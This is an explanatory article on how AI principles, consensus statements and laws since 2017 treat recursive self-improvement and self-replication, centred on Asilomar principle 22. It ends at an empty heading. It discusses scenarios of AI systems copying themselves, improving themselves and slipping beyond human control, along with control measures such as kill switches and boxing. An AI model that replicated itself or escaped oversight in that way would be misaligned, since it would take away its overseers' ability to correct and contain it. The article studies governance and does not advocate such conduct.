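# Self-improvement clauses in AI principles and scientists' consensus statements since 2017

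## What a self-improvement clause is

A self-improvement clause is a sentence in a principle, statement, pledge or law that limits AI systems improving themselves, copying themselves or building their own successors. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 include one. Another is a red line (a behaviour that must never occur, rather than one that people should manage) from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. These clauses are rarely longer than a sentence or two, so their meaning depends heavily on words like "improve", "copy" and "approval". They also assume an argument from the 1960s that most of the documents don't explain.

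### Improving and copying

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which can then do the same. The repetition is the most important part. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who is sceptical of the whole idea, points out that people use "self-improvement" for quite different achievements. By his account, AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself within a fixed learning framework that people had designed, while the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at producing the next ones. The second is closer to recursive self-improvement, though Klainerman sees nothing in it close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

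*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) contrasts recursive self-improvement with ordinary research, in which the products get better but the process does not become more efficient, and each further step takes more human effort. In recursive self-improvement, the research process is used to improve itself.

The word "self" is a little misleading. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what it refers to. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it can be an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, provided that each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. On that reading, a company could be part of a self-improvement loop even if no model ever edited its own code.

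AI companies disagree about how much human involvement the term "recursive self-improvement" allows. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strict definition, reserving the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet." Under the looser definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, because people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the computer scientist John Thickstun told Fortune. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement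 depends on the definition, and a clause that uses the phrase without defining it leaves the reader to choose one.

Self-replication is easier to define. It means that an AI system makes a separate, running copy of itself. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) adds that the copy must have the same functionality and that the system must plan and carry out the copying alone. The copy has to start up as a service that can take instructions, so duplicating a file is not enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists the parts that have to move to other machines: the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training), its application code and the software environment it runs in. Neither definition covers an engineer starting a thousand copies of a model on a company's servers.

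Self-improvement and self-replication often appear in the same sentence, even though a copy is no more capable than the original. One link is that extra copies can do extra research. Scribner (2026) reports another in *What "RSI" means*, a worry about selection: if systems can copy themselves, the ones best at acquiring computing power and money will grow fastest.

### Why a loop differs from steady progress

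In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers repeats a toy calculation by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers always takes two years of design work, and that the designers are AI systems running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. After *n* doublings, the time elapsed is 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, which is always less than four years. Human designers would need two years for every doubling because their thinking does not speed up.

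| Computer speed, compared with the start | Years elapsed, human designers | Years elapsed, AI designers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 4 | 3 |
| 8 times | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 8 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 times | 20 | 3.996 |

In the human column, speed grows exponentially, so its growth rate stays constant, while in the AI column the growth rate rises as the speed rises. Mathematicians call this second pattern hyperbolic growth. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that, in theory, it reaches infinity in a finite time.

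No real system does that, and Chalmers acknowledges that physics imposes limits. The more useful objection is to the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that good ideas become harder to find. If each doubling took twice as much work as the one before, the extra work would exactly offset the designers' extra speed, and the doublings would stay two years apart. Thorstad cites semiconductors, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 while chip capacity kept doubling roughly every two years.

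In the toy calculation, though, that figure only moves the limit from four years to roughly four years and eight months. An eighteenfold increase over some 21 doublings means about 14% more work per doubling, far less than 100%. The bigger problem is that the calculation treats research as pure thinking. Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers must wait for their experiments to finish, and that thinking alone cannot make a chip factory arbitrarily fast. Growth of this kind has also tended to level off in the past. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that extrapolated hyperbolic growth in the world's population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

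Whether a self-improvement loop leads to self-amplifying growth depends on the balance between how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next one is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this balance a "recursive reproduction number" and says self-amplifying growth begins when the speedup outweighs the added difficulty, however intelligent the system is by then.

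### Good's argument and the wish for a rule

The argument behind the clauses comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings often omit this condition, and Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before it.

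The argument assumes that general intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. It also assumes that a more intelligent machine is better at making intelligent machines, and that this holds at each step. Chalmers grants the first assumption for the sake of argument and defends the second. Thorstad disputes how fast the steps can come, comparing research to a fishing pond where the easy fish are caught first.

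Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he did not want a ban. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he thought the explosion might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

Still, a reader could easily get from there to a rule about this one process. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors, on principles Good did not try to guess, so the first machine has to be docile and every later one has to stay that way. According to Anthropic, this could fail if rare faults in today's models compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. In the toy calculation,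 half of the four years pass before the first doubling, and only about six weeks remain after the fifth. If anything like that calculation holds, a rule that took effect only after obvious signs of trouble would come too late.

Chalmers qualifies his argument with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones. One of his examples is people deciding that an intelligence explosion would be bad and preventing the research. A self-improvement clause tries to put that sort of decision, or a milder version of it, into words.

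Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures that would make companies' work more visible. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found some of them through published work on this subject, so the proportion who named this risk probably overstates concern in the field at large.

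### Kinds of document and their force

The same clause can bind a company or nobody, depending on the document it appears in. A principle states a general aim, and people endorse it by adding their names. A consensus statement is a text that the participants in a meeting agree on and sign. Neither has legal force, so their influence depends on the signatories' reputations and on whether someone with more power adopts the wording.

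A research agenda calls for work on a problem but doesn't prohibit anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda, despite being called a consensus, and its topics include ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. It lists contributors, who helped write the text or commented on it and may not endorse every line, rather than signatories, who endorse the text.

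Company policies have more practical effect because the company making the promise also builds the systems. The relevant policies are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer sets capability thresholds (levels of ability that require stronger safeguards) and says what it will do when a model reaches one. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published one by December 2025. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports growing concern among safety researchers that developers are quietly raising their thresholds under competitive pressure.

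Only laws have an outside enforcer. The EU's AI Act sets safety requirements for companies that used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, according to a guide by the testing organisation METR. A Code of Practice sets out steps developers can take to comply, and the guide gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, makes part of a voluntary practice mandatory by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

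### Five questions for reading a clause

1. Which act does it cover? Copying and improving are separate acts, and improving runs from a program tuning its own settings to one designing its successor. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts the work by what the system improves and by how far people remain in the loop. Much of what it covers is already routine in industry, so a clause that catches every kind of self-improvement would forbid ordinary practice.

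2. Does it limit what a system does, or what it is able to do? A system that copies itself in a laboratory test because researchers set it that task has shown an ability. It has not shown that it would do so unasked. A rule about conduct leaves a developer free to build a system with the ability and then guard it; a rule about ability does not.

3. Who carries the duty? If the grammatical subject of a clause is "AI systems", no person or company has yet promised anything, and nobody can fine a machine. The duty might fall on the developer, on whoever runs the system, or on a government.

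4. What makes the act permissible? Some clauses might allow nothing at all, others might ask for safety measures or a person's approval. Approval can mean a decision on each change or one signature covering thousands. The difference is a practical one: at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, human review of code has become a bottleneck.

5. Who checks? The act may well happen out of sight. Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments increasingly to keep the systems best at AI research for internal use. Even invited outsiders depend on the company for what they can publish. When METR estimated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Salvaggio notes, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

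## 2017: The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop AI. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, drew them up with the participants of a conference it held in California in January 2017. Principle 22 allows AI systems that improve or copy themselves if they are kept under "strict safety and control measures", but it doesn't specify the measures or who should apply them.

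### Drafting the list

The conference ran from 5 to 8 January at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers wanted to find out whether people in AI had a shared vision for the technology. Before the meeting, they compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI from existing reports on its opportunities and threats, and condensed the overlapping ones into draft principles. They then surveyed the attendees and revised the draft heavily. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin, an attendee and philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, described the result as something like a meta-analysis because it consolidated earlier proposals from groups such as Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House.

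At Asilomar, small groups revised the draft, adding several principles, rewording others and in some cases producing rival versions of the same one. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist and one of the organisers, recalled in Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017) that most of the principles had seemed obviously sound over lunch and that people modified only some. The institute then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of attendees.

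*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) puts the attendance at over 1,000, almost certainly by mistake, since the institute's own page on the event, *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), lists about 160 people. If all of them voted, about sixteen opponents were enough to block a version. A threshold that high favours wording that people with quite different expectations can accept, which probably explains part of the vagueness of principle 22. It's hard to tell whether anyone proposed a stricter version, because the institute's account doesn't reproduce the rejected versions. Participants also met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it.

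Some of them had already spent an afternoon on the subject on 4 January, at a workshop for the institute's grant recipients. Researchers gave talks on verification and safe self-modification, and then a panel discussed "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Since "no takeoff" was one of the options, the specialists were still debating whether the process behind principle 22 would happen at all.

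### The 1975 precedent

Asilomar was already famous for a meeting about genetic engineering, whose history Blue and Hogan summarise. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about the hazards of such recombinant DNA, and in 1974 a committee that Berg chaired called for a moratorium, the first voluntary halt to research in the history of molecular biology. In February 1975, 140 scientists met at Asilomar, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, to set the conditions for lifting it. They settled on containment, using physical and biological barriers to keep new organisms from escaping. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned these conditions into guidelines for the research it funded.

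The Future of Life Institute's account of the drafting doesn't mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, but others compared the two meetings. GeekWire did so in January 2017, and Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, called the 2017 meeting a similar discussion. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who attended, suspected that within a decade people would consider the two conferences equally important, according to Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017). Both times, an invited group of specialists met at Asilomar to agree on rules for their own field before anything had gone badly wrong.

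The results were less alike. The biologists needed an agreement to restart experiments they had stopped, while the AI researchers had not stopped any work. The institute did not call for a six-month pause on the largest training runs until March 2023. The biologists also specified safeguards, which a body that could withhold funding then adopted. Berg later attributed the success of 1975 to a focus on plausible risks that technical experts could feasibly address. Principle 22, by contrast, concerns systems that did not yet exist. Its phrase about growing "quantity" would still have made sense to the biologists, because a single escaped bacterium can multiply.

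### The wording of principle 22

The recursive self-improvement principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate", but only if they do so in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". "Quality" presumably refers to self-improvement and "quantity" to self-replication.

The condition about rapid growth excludes ordinary practice. A program that tunes its own settings improves itself in a sense, but nobody expects runaway growth from it. It is unclear how fast growth must be to count as "rapid", and in Yudkowsky's toy calculation the first doubling is no faster than it would be with human designers. The word "could" is useful because it makes the principle apply before the growth is visible, but it also requires someone to make a forecast, and forecasts differ a lot. Thorstad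 doubts that the growth would be fast, so he would probably apply the principle to far fewer systems than Chalmers would.

The phrase "designed to" has become more of a problem since 2017. It makes the principle depend on the developer's purpose rather than on what a system does or can do. That suited a system like AlphaGo, which played Go because its makers had built it to. But general-purpose models pick up abilities that nobody planned, and if one turns out to be able to copy itself to another machine, its developer can truthfully say that nobody designed it to. The principle covers more if "system" means the whole arrangement of agents, tests and computers that a company sets up to automate its research, because the company does design that arrangement to produce better models. It is unclear from the wording which reading is right.

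Principle 22 uses "must", as do principles 13 and 21, while the other twenty use "should" or something weaker. But its grammatical subject is "AI systems", and it doesn't specify who must apply the measures. Other principles are more specific about who is responsible. Principle 5 applies to "teams developing AI systems", which should cooperate on safety standards, and principle 9 gives designers and builders a responsibility for the moral implications of what they make. A reader could infer from principle 9 that the duty in principle 22 falls on developers.

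Principle 22 leaves the measures just as open to interpretation. In Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), Susan Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, mentioned two that people were discussing at the time, kill switches and "boxing" (isolating a system from the outside world). Schneider wasn't sure that they would work against a system smarter than people, but thought them better than nothing. Schneider also doubted that anyone could verify the safety of a superintelligent program that constantly rewrites its own code. An inspection could establish the safety of only the version inspected. The principle doesn't require that the measures work, and, unlike the 2024 Beijing statement, it doesn't require human approval.

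The principle on recursive self-improvement also does not provide for an outside auditor. Under Principle 8, when an AI system takes part in a judicial decision, a "competent human authority" should be able to audit the explanation. The participants had therefore thought about outside audits but did not extend the idea to systems that improve themselves.

The principle leaves so much open that people who disagree about the future can all accept it. Someone who thinks runaway self-improvement is impossible can sign it because they expect it never to apply. Yampolskiy also signed it, and he expects people to lose all control over superintelligent systems. If he is right, no control measure is strict enough for a system on its way to superintelligence, and the principle comes close to a ban.

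### Principles 19, 21 and 23

Principle 22 is one of five under the heading "Longer-term Issues", and three of the others affect how to read it. Under principle 19, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there is no consensus about them. Anyone who accepts this can't dismiss principle 22 by saying that AI will never become that capable. Yampolskiy defended principle 19 by comparing it to cryptography, where people plan for the worst case by default. He argued that if researchers prepare for AI that is as capable as possible and turn out to be wrong, they will still be well prepared. This leaves out the resources that this preparation would take. Selman read principle 19 as meaning that nobody should assume either that superhuman AI will arrive or that it can't, but its wording only covers assumptions about upper limits.

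Principle 21 requires efforts to reduce AI risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin agreed with the general idea but found "commensurate" hard to apply. He gave the example of a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world and has a probability of 0.000001%, which deserves almost no attention if judged by its probability but more than nearly anything else if judged by its damage. Multiplying the two doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on who is counted. If the catastrophe killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss would be 75 lives, about as many as in the crash of a small airliner. If one also counts the future generations who would never be born, the expected loss can become enormous. Lin worried that such calculations would mislead people.

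Principle 22 requires "strict" measures for any system that meets its conditions, however small the estimated risk. Self-improvement was evidently thought to need more than the general rule on risks, though the institute gives no reason in its account of the drafting.

Under principle 23, people should develop superintelligence, to which self-improvement might lead, only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone, not a single country or organisation. Like principle 22, it sets a condition on development rather than forbidding it. Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious principle, and asked whose ethics would count if people don't share any. Schneider answered that the ideals would have to stay thin, because fewer people agree as more content is added. Specifying the safety measures in principle 22 in more detail could likewise reduce agreement on them.

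### Who signed

The Future of Life Institute published the list as an open letter that anyone could sign. GeekWire counted more than 800 names in January 2017, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER 2017) counted over 1,500 on 31 January. The institute's page for the letter includes an older, undated count of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. The counter on that page showed 5,720 in April 2026, and the institute's *FLI Open Letters* page gave the same figure in May. The Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* divides that total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, fewer than a third, and 3,923 others.

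The signatories include people with influence over AI companies. GeekWire named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind; Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI in 2015; the futurist Ray Kurzweil, then at Google; Ho John Lee of Microsoft; and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM Research, and the IBM researcher Francesca Rossi also signed. The list of attendees includes Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Larry Page of Google. But attendees did not have to sign, and those who signed did not commit their employers.

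People could sign the Asilomar principles without agreeing with every line. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, liked the idea of a collective statement and signed despite not agreeing "with all the wordings", according to Conn's *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017). Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was "a little bit torn" about signing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. Because the 5,720 signatures are for the whole set of principles, the best evidence of support for principle 22 in particular is the vote at the conference, where people judged each principle separately.

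### Objections and replies

Hardly anyone objected to principle 22. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists follow-up articles on privacy, income inequality, the arms race and other themes, but none with self-improvement in its title. Bengio, Lin, Schneider, Selman, Weld and Yampolskiy commented on individual principles in their interviews, but none discussed this one. The relevant criticism was directed at the other long-term principles or at the Asilomar effort as a whole.

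Weld thought that principles 19 and 21 were hard to disagree with but rested on an unstated premise, that AI might soon become superhuman or threaten human existence. Weld considered this a distraction from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. In Weld's view, a system's danger depends less on its intelligence than on how much it can do without supervision. Weld's example was Knight Capital's automated trading system, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, a much more intelligent system, had hurt nobody. Weld thought AI systems would build other AI systems "maybe someday in the distant future".

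Selman replied, in effect, that the risk was certainly not zero and the possible harm very large, so some researchers should work on it even if most did not. Weld agreed and applauded support for such research, so the two differed mainly over how much attention it deserved. Weld was wrong about the timing, since less than ten years later Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of its model research and development. The Knight Capital example still holds, and it suggests a gap in principle 22, because a system can do great damage quickly without improving or copying itself.

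Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI and had also been at Asilomar, went further at a conference in March 2018. Metz reports that he said the people who shared Musk's fears were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument". The Asilomar programme doesn't support this. When a moderator there asked a panel of nine whether superintelligence was possible, eight said yes and Musk jokingly said no. The panel included Selman, Hassabis and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. But Asilomar's organisers had chosen whom to invite, so the panel's answers can't show what AI researchers in general believed.

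Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI safety and attended the institute's previous conference in 2015, refused to sign for a different reason. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) argued that advanced AI would act in ways too complex and subtle for people to notice, so the public needed to know what each system was for and how it worked. The principles required transparency only about the causes of harm and about judicial decisions. Many of the principles were also ambiguous, so the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret them reasonably.

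Hibbard anticipated two objections. The first was that openness would help malicious people build dangerous AI. Hibbard answered that respectable firms also hide things, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software, and that governments could detect secret projects by their heavy use of processors and electricity and their need for data about the world. The point about data is weaker for self-improvement, because a system working on its own code inside a company's data centre may need little contact with the outside world, though it would still use a lot of computing power. The second objection was the loss of competitive advantage, which Hibbard thought the stakes outweighed. Hibbard's main point suits principle 22 well, though the essay doesn't mention the principle, because outsiders can't tell whether a system is "designed to" improve itself without knowing its purpose.

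Others objected to the way the institute had produced the list. Stilgoe and Maynard (2017), in *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, approved of the contents but found them "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", the sort of thing nobody could oppose. Maynard had attended the conference. Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, later made a related point about the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where the researchers who would be bound by the rules had also set the agenda. Blue and Hogan extend this criticism to 2017, arguing that the Asilomar model leaves the public and regulators to react to terms that technologists have already set, and that it strengthens industry's control over the rules. They add that biologists, lawyers and ethicists who met 25 years after the original conference concluded that the model no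 longer fitted even biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had grown so strong.

Blue and Hogan exaggerate when they describe much of the 2017 programme as concerned with ways around regulation. One of its main sessions was about how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI, and its panels included people from Human Rights Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union and the United Nations. Their main complaint is harder to answer, because Musk sponsored the conference, donated $10 million to the institute, co-founded an AI laboratory and signed the principles, while no member of the public had a vote.

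The participants made more modest claims for the list than its critics had feared. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the list would provide "material for vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals". Selman said that researchers should bring the issues to wider attention and that policymakers and the public would have to decide. Schneider had no idea how anyone would put the principles into practice worldwide, but suggested that regulators could help domestically, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Lin thought norms were much better than nothing, but expected "a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence. A funding agency had given force to the biologists' rules within about a year. The Asilomar AI Principles had no such backer, although California's legislature later endorsed them in resolutions,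 including the one in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023).

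## 2018 to 2023: The Asilomar wording in legislatures and later AI principles

In the six years after the Asilomar conference, principle 22 made little progress. California's legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar principles in 2018, but the resolution had no legal force, and a second attempt in 2023 passed only one of the two houses. The best-known sets of AI principles from 2018 and 2019 contain no self-improvement clause. Governments began to discuss the risk of losing control of AI in 2023, but that year's main statements don't contain a self-improvement clause either.

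### California's resolutions

Kevin Kiley, a member of the California Assembly (the legislature's lower house), introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 in April 2018. According to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly adopted it on 25 June and the Senate voted 39 to 0 for it on 30 August. The resolution had 73 sponsors, and LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) lists 52 of them as Democrats and 20 as Republicans.

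The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces every principle in full, including principle 22, on recursive self-improvement. The legislature expresses its support for all of them as "guiding values for the development of artificial intelligence and of related public policy". It doesn't single out principle 22 or explain how to apply it. The resolution's only requirement is that the Assembly's chief clerk send copies of it to Kiley.

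In Nick-Kearney's *Kiley*, an interview for the news service Techwire, Kiley described California's resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles as a way to begin a dialogue with legislators and "put some of these issues on people's radar". Kiley also thought it would help California keep its competitive edge in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The institute called the vote historic but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

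A concurrent resolution can't create such policies, whatever its wording. The state constitution, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Constitution*, allows the legislature to make law only by statute and to enact a statute only by bill. The legislature's joint rules, adopted in *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 1* (2023), state that concurrent resolutions are not bills under that provision. Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature* adds that a resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and doesn't go to the governor for approval. One of its examples is a 2019 resolution recognising Infrastructure Week. The California Globe lists 229 Assembly concurrent resolutions for the 2023–24 session.

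Even as a statute, principle 22 would have been hard to enforce, given how much it leaves open.

In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, tried to renew the endorsement with Assembly Concurrent Resolution 96, whose text is nearly identical to that of ACR 215. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly adopted it on 14 August by 74 votes to 0. Nine days later the Senate referred it to its judiciary committee, where it stayed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024, but this must be an error, because the Senate never voted on it. The two-year session ended that day, so the date probably marks when the resolution lapsed. Of the two resolutions, only ACR 215 passed both houses.

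The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had considered ACR 96 in July 2023. Its staff analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), gives some idea of what legislators thought they were endorsing. The analyst describes the years since 2017 as "several lifetimes" in technology but finds the principles as relevant as ever. The practical examples are facial recognition, licence plate readers, social media feeds and automated decisions. The analysis mentions Principle 22 only in its list of the principles.

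The analyst also mentions the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed that May, and says ACR 96 "does not speak specifically to the existential threat". This is odd, since principle 21 explicitly mentions existential risks. No organisation registered support or opposition, so nobody gave the committee a reason to look more closely.

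On the day ACR 96 went to the Senate's judiciary committee, the legislature finished passing a rival resolution on AI. According to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), that resolution committed the legislature to the principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which concern matters like discrimination and privacy rather than self-improvement. The California State Assembly (2023) noted that ChatGPT had generated the resolution's text.

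### Principles without the clause, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, fifteen months after Altman, Sutskever and Amodei attended the Asilomar conference. The company's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI research is economically valuable work, so a system that met this definition could well help build its successor, but the Charter contains no limit on systems that do so.

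The Charter's strongest safety commitment concerns competition between developers. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This commitment could slow a race towards self-improving AI, but once the race was over, the winner could let its system improve itself without breaking any promise in the Charter. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five newer principles for the company, again without a self-improvement clause. Altman did expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.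 OpenAI covers self-improvement in its frontier safety framework instead.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and six other countries joined its members in endorsing them. This time governments had agreed on their own text, whereas California had only endorsed one written by researchers. The OECD principles say that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle. This would also apply to self-improving systems, but the principles contain no separate rule for them.

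The 15 *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) appeared in the same week. The organisations that endorsed them included Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*. Two of the principles come close to addressing self-improvement. "Control Risks" requires continuous efforts to make AI systems more reliable and controllable, and "Long-term Planning" encourages research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. The principles set no conditions on building AGI or superintelligence. The lead drafter was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). He signed the first IDAIS statement in 2023.

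In 2020, Harvard researchers Fjeld, Achten and colleagues compared 36 sets of principles, including the Asilomar list, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. They found eight common themes made up of 47 principles, none of which is about self-improvement or self-replication. The theme of human control mostly concerns a person's right to have a human review an automated decision, or to opt out of one. Other principles call for predictability and attention to long-term effects. Because the survey was designed to find what the documents had in common, it could easily have missed a clause that appeared in only one or two of them. It is therefore good evidence that principle 22 had not been widely adopted, but weaker evidence that nobody else had written anything similar.

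Blue and Hogan, citing the Harvard survey, credit the Asilomar list as a whole with helping to set the agenda for later frameworks. Its sentence on self-improvement, however, was not among the parts that spread.

None of these documents explains why it has no self-improvement clause. The closest to an explanation is another Beijing principle, "Adaptation and Moderation", under which governance should match the "development status" of AI so as not to hinder its proper use. By that standard, a rule for self-improving systems might have seemed premature in 2019. But the drafters never gave this reason, and it would fit poorly with their own recommendation to study superintelligence.

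### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for six months. According to Blue and Hogan, the pause was meant to give the developers and outside experts time to work out safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

The institute quoted principle 20 of its own Asilomar list in the letter, on planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", rather than principle 22. The letter has no self-improvement clause. It does include a question about whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart" people, which resembles the worry about "quantity" and "quality" in principle 22, but it doesn't specify how the machines would become so numerous or clever.

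Unlike principle 22, a pause of this kind would have assigned the duty to AI developers, with a fairly simple test of whether a company was training a model more powerful than GPT-4. For six months there would have been no stronger successor, whether designed by people or by AI systems. But a developer could still have run any number of copies of GPT-4, or had the model rewrite the software around it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine later did with its own coding tools. After the six months, self-improvement would have been as unrestricted as before unless the new protocols covered it.

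Blue and Hogan thought a pause had almost no chance of happening because it conflicted with the companies' pursuit of profit. They also report a more basic objection from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, researchers known for criticizing large language models. The four argue that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and attribute agency to them, which draws attention away from the responsibility of the companies that build and profit from them.

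They were objecting to the letter, but the second half of their argument also applies to principle 22, which doesn't mention developers. Someone who accepts that argument could still support self-improvement clauses, provided each one names a company and restricts what it builds.

### The first IDAIS meeting

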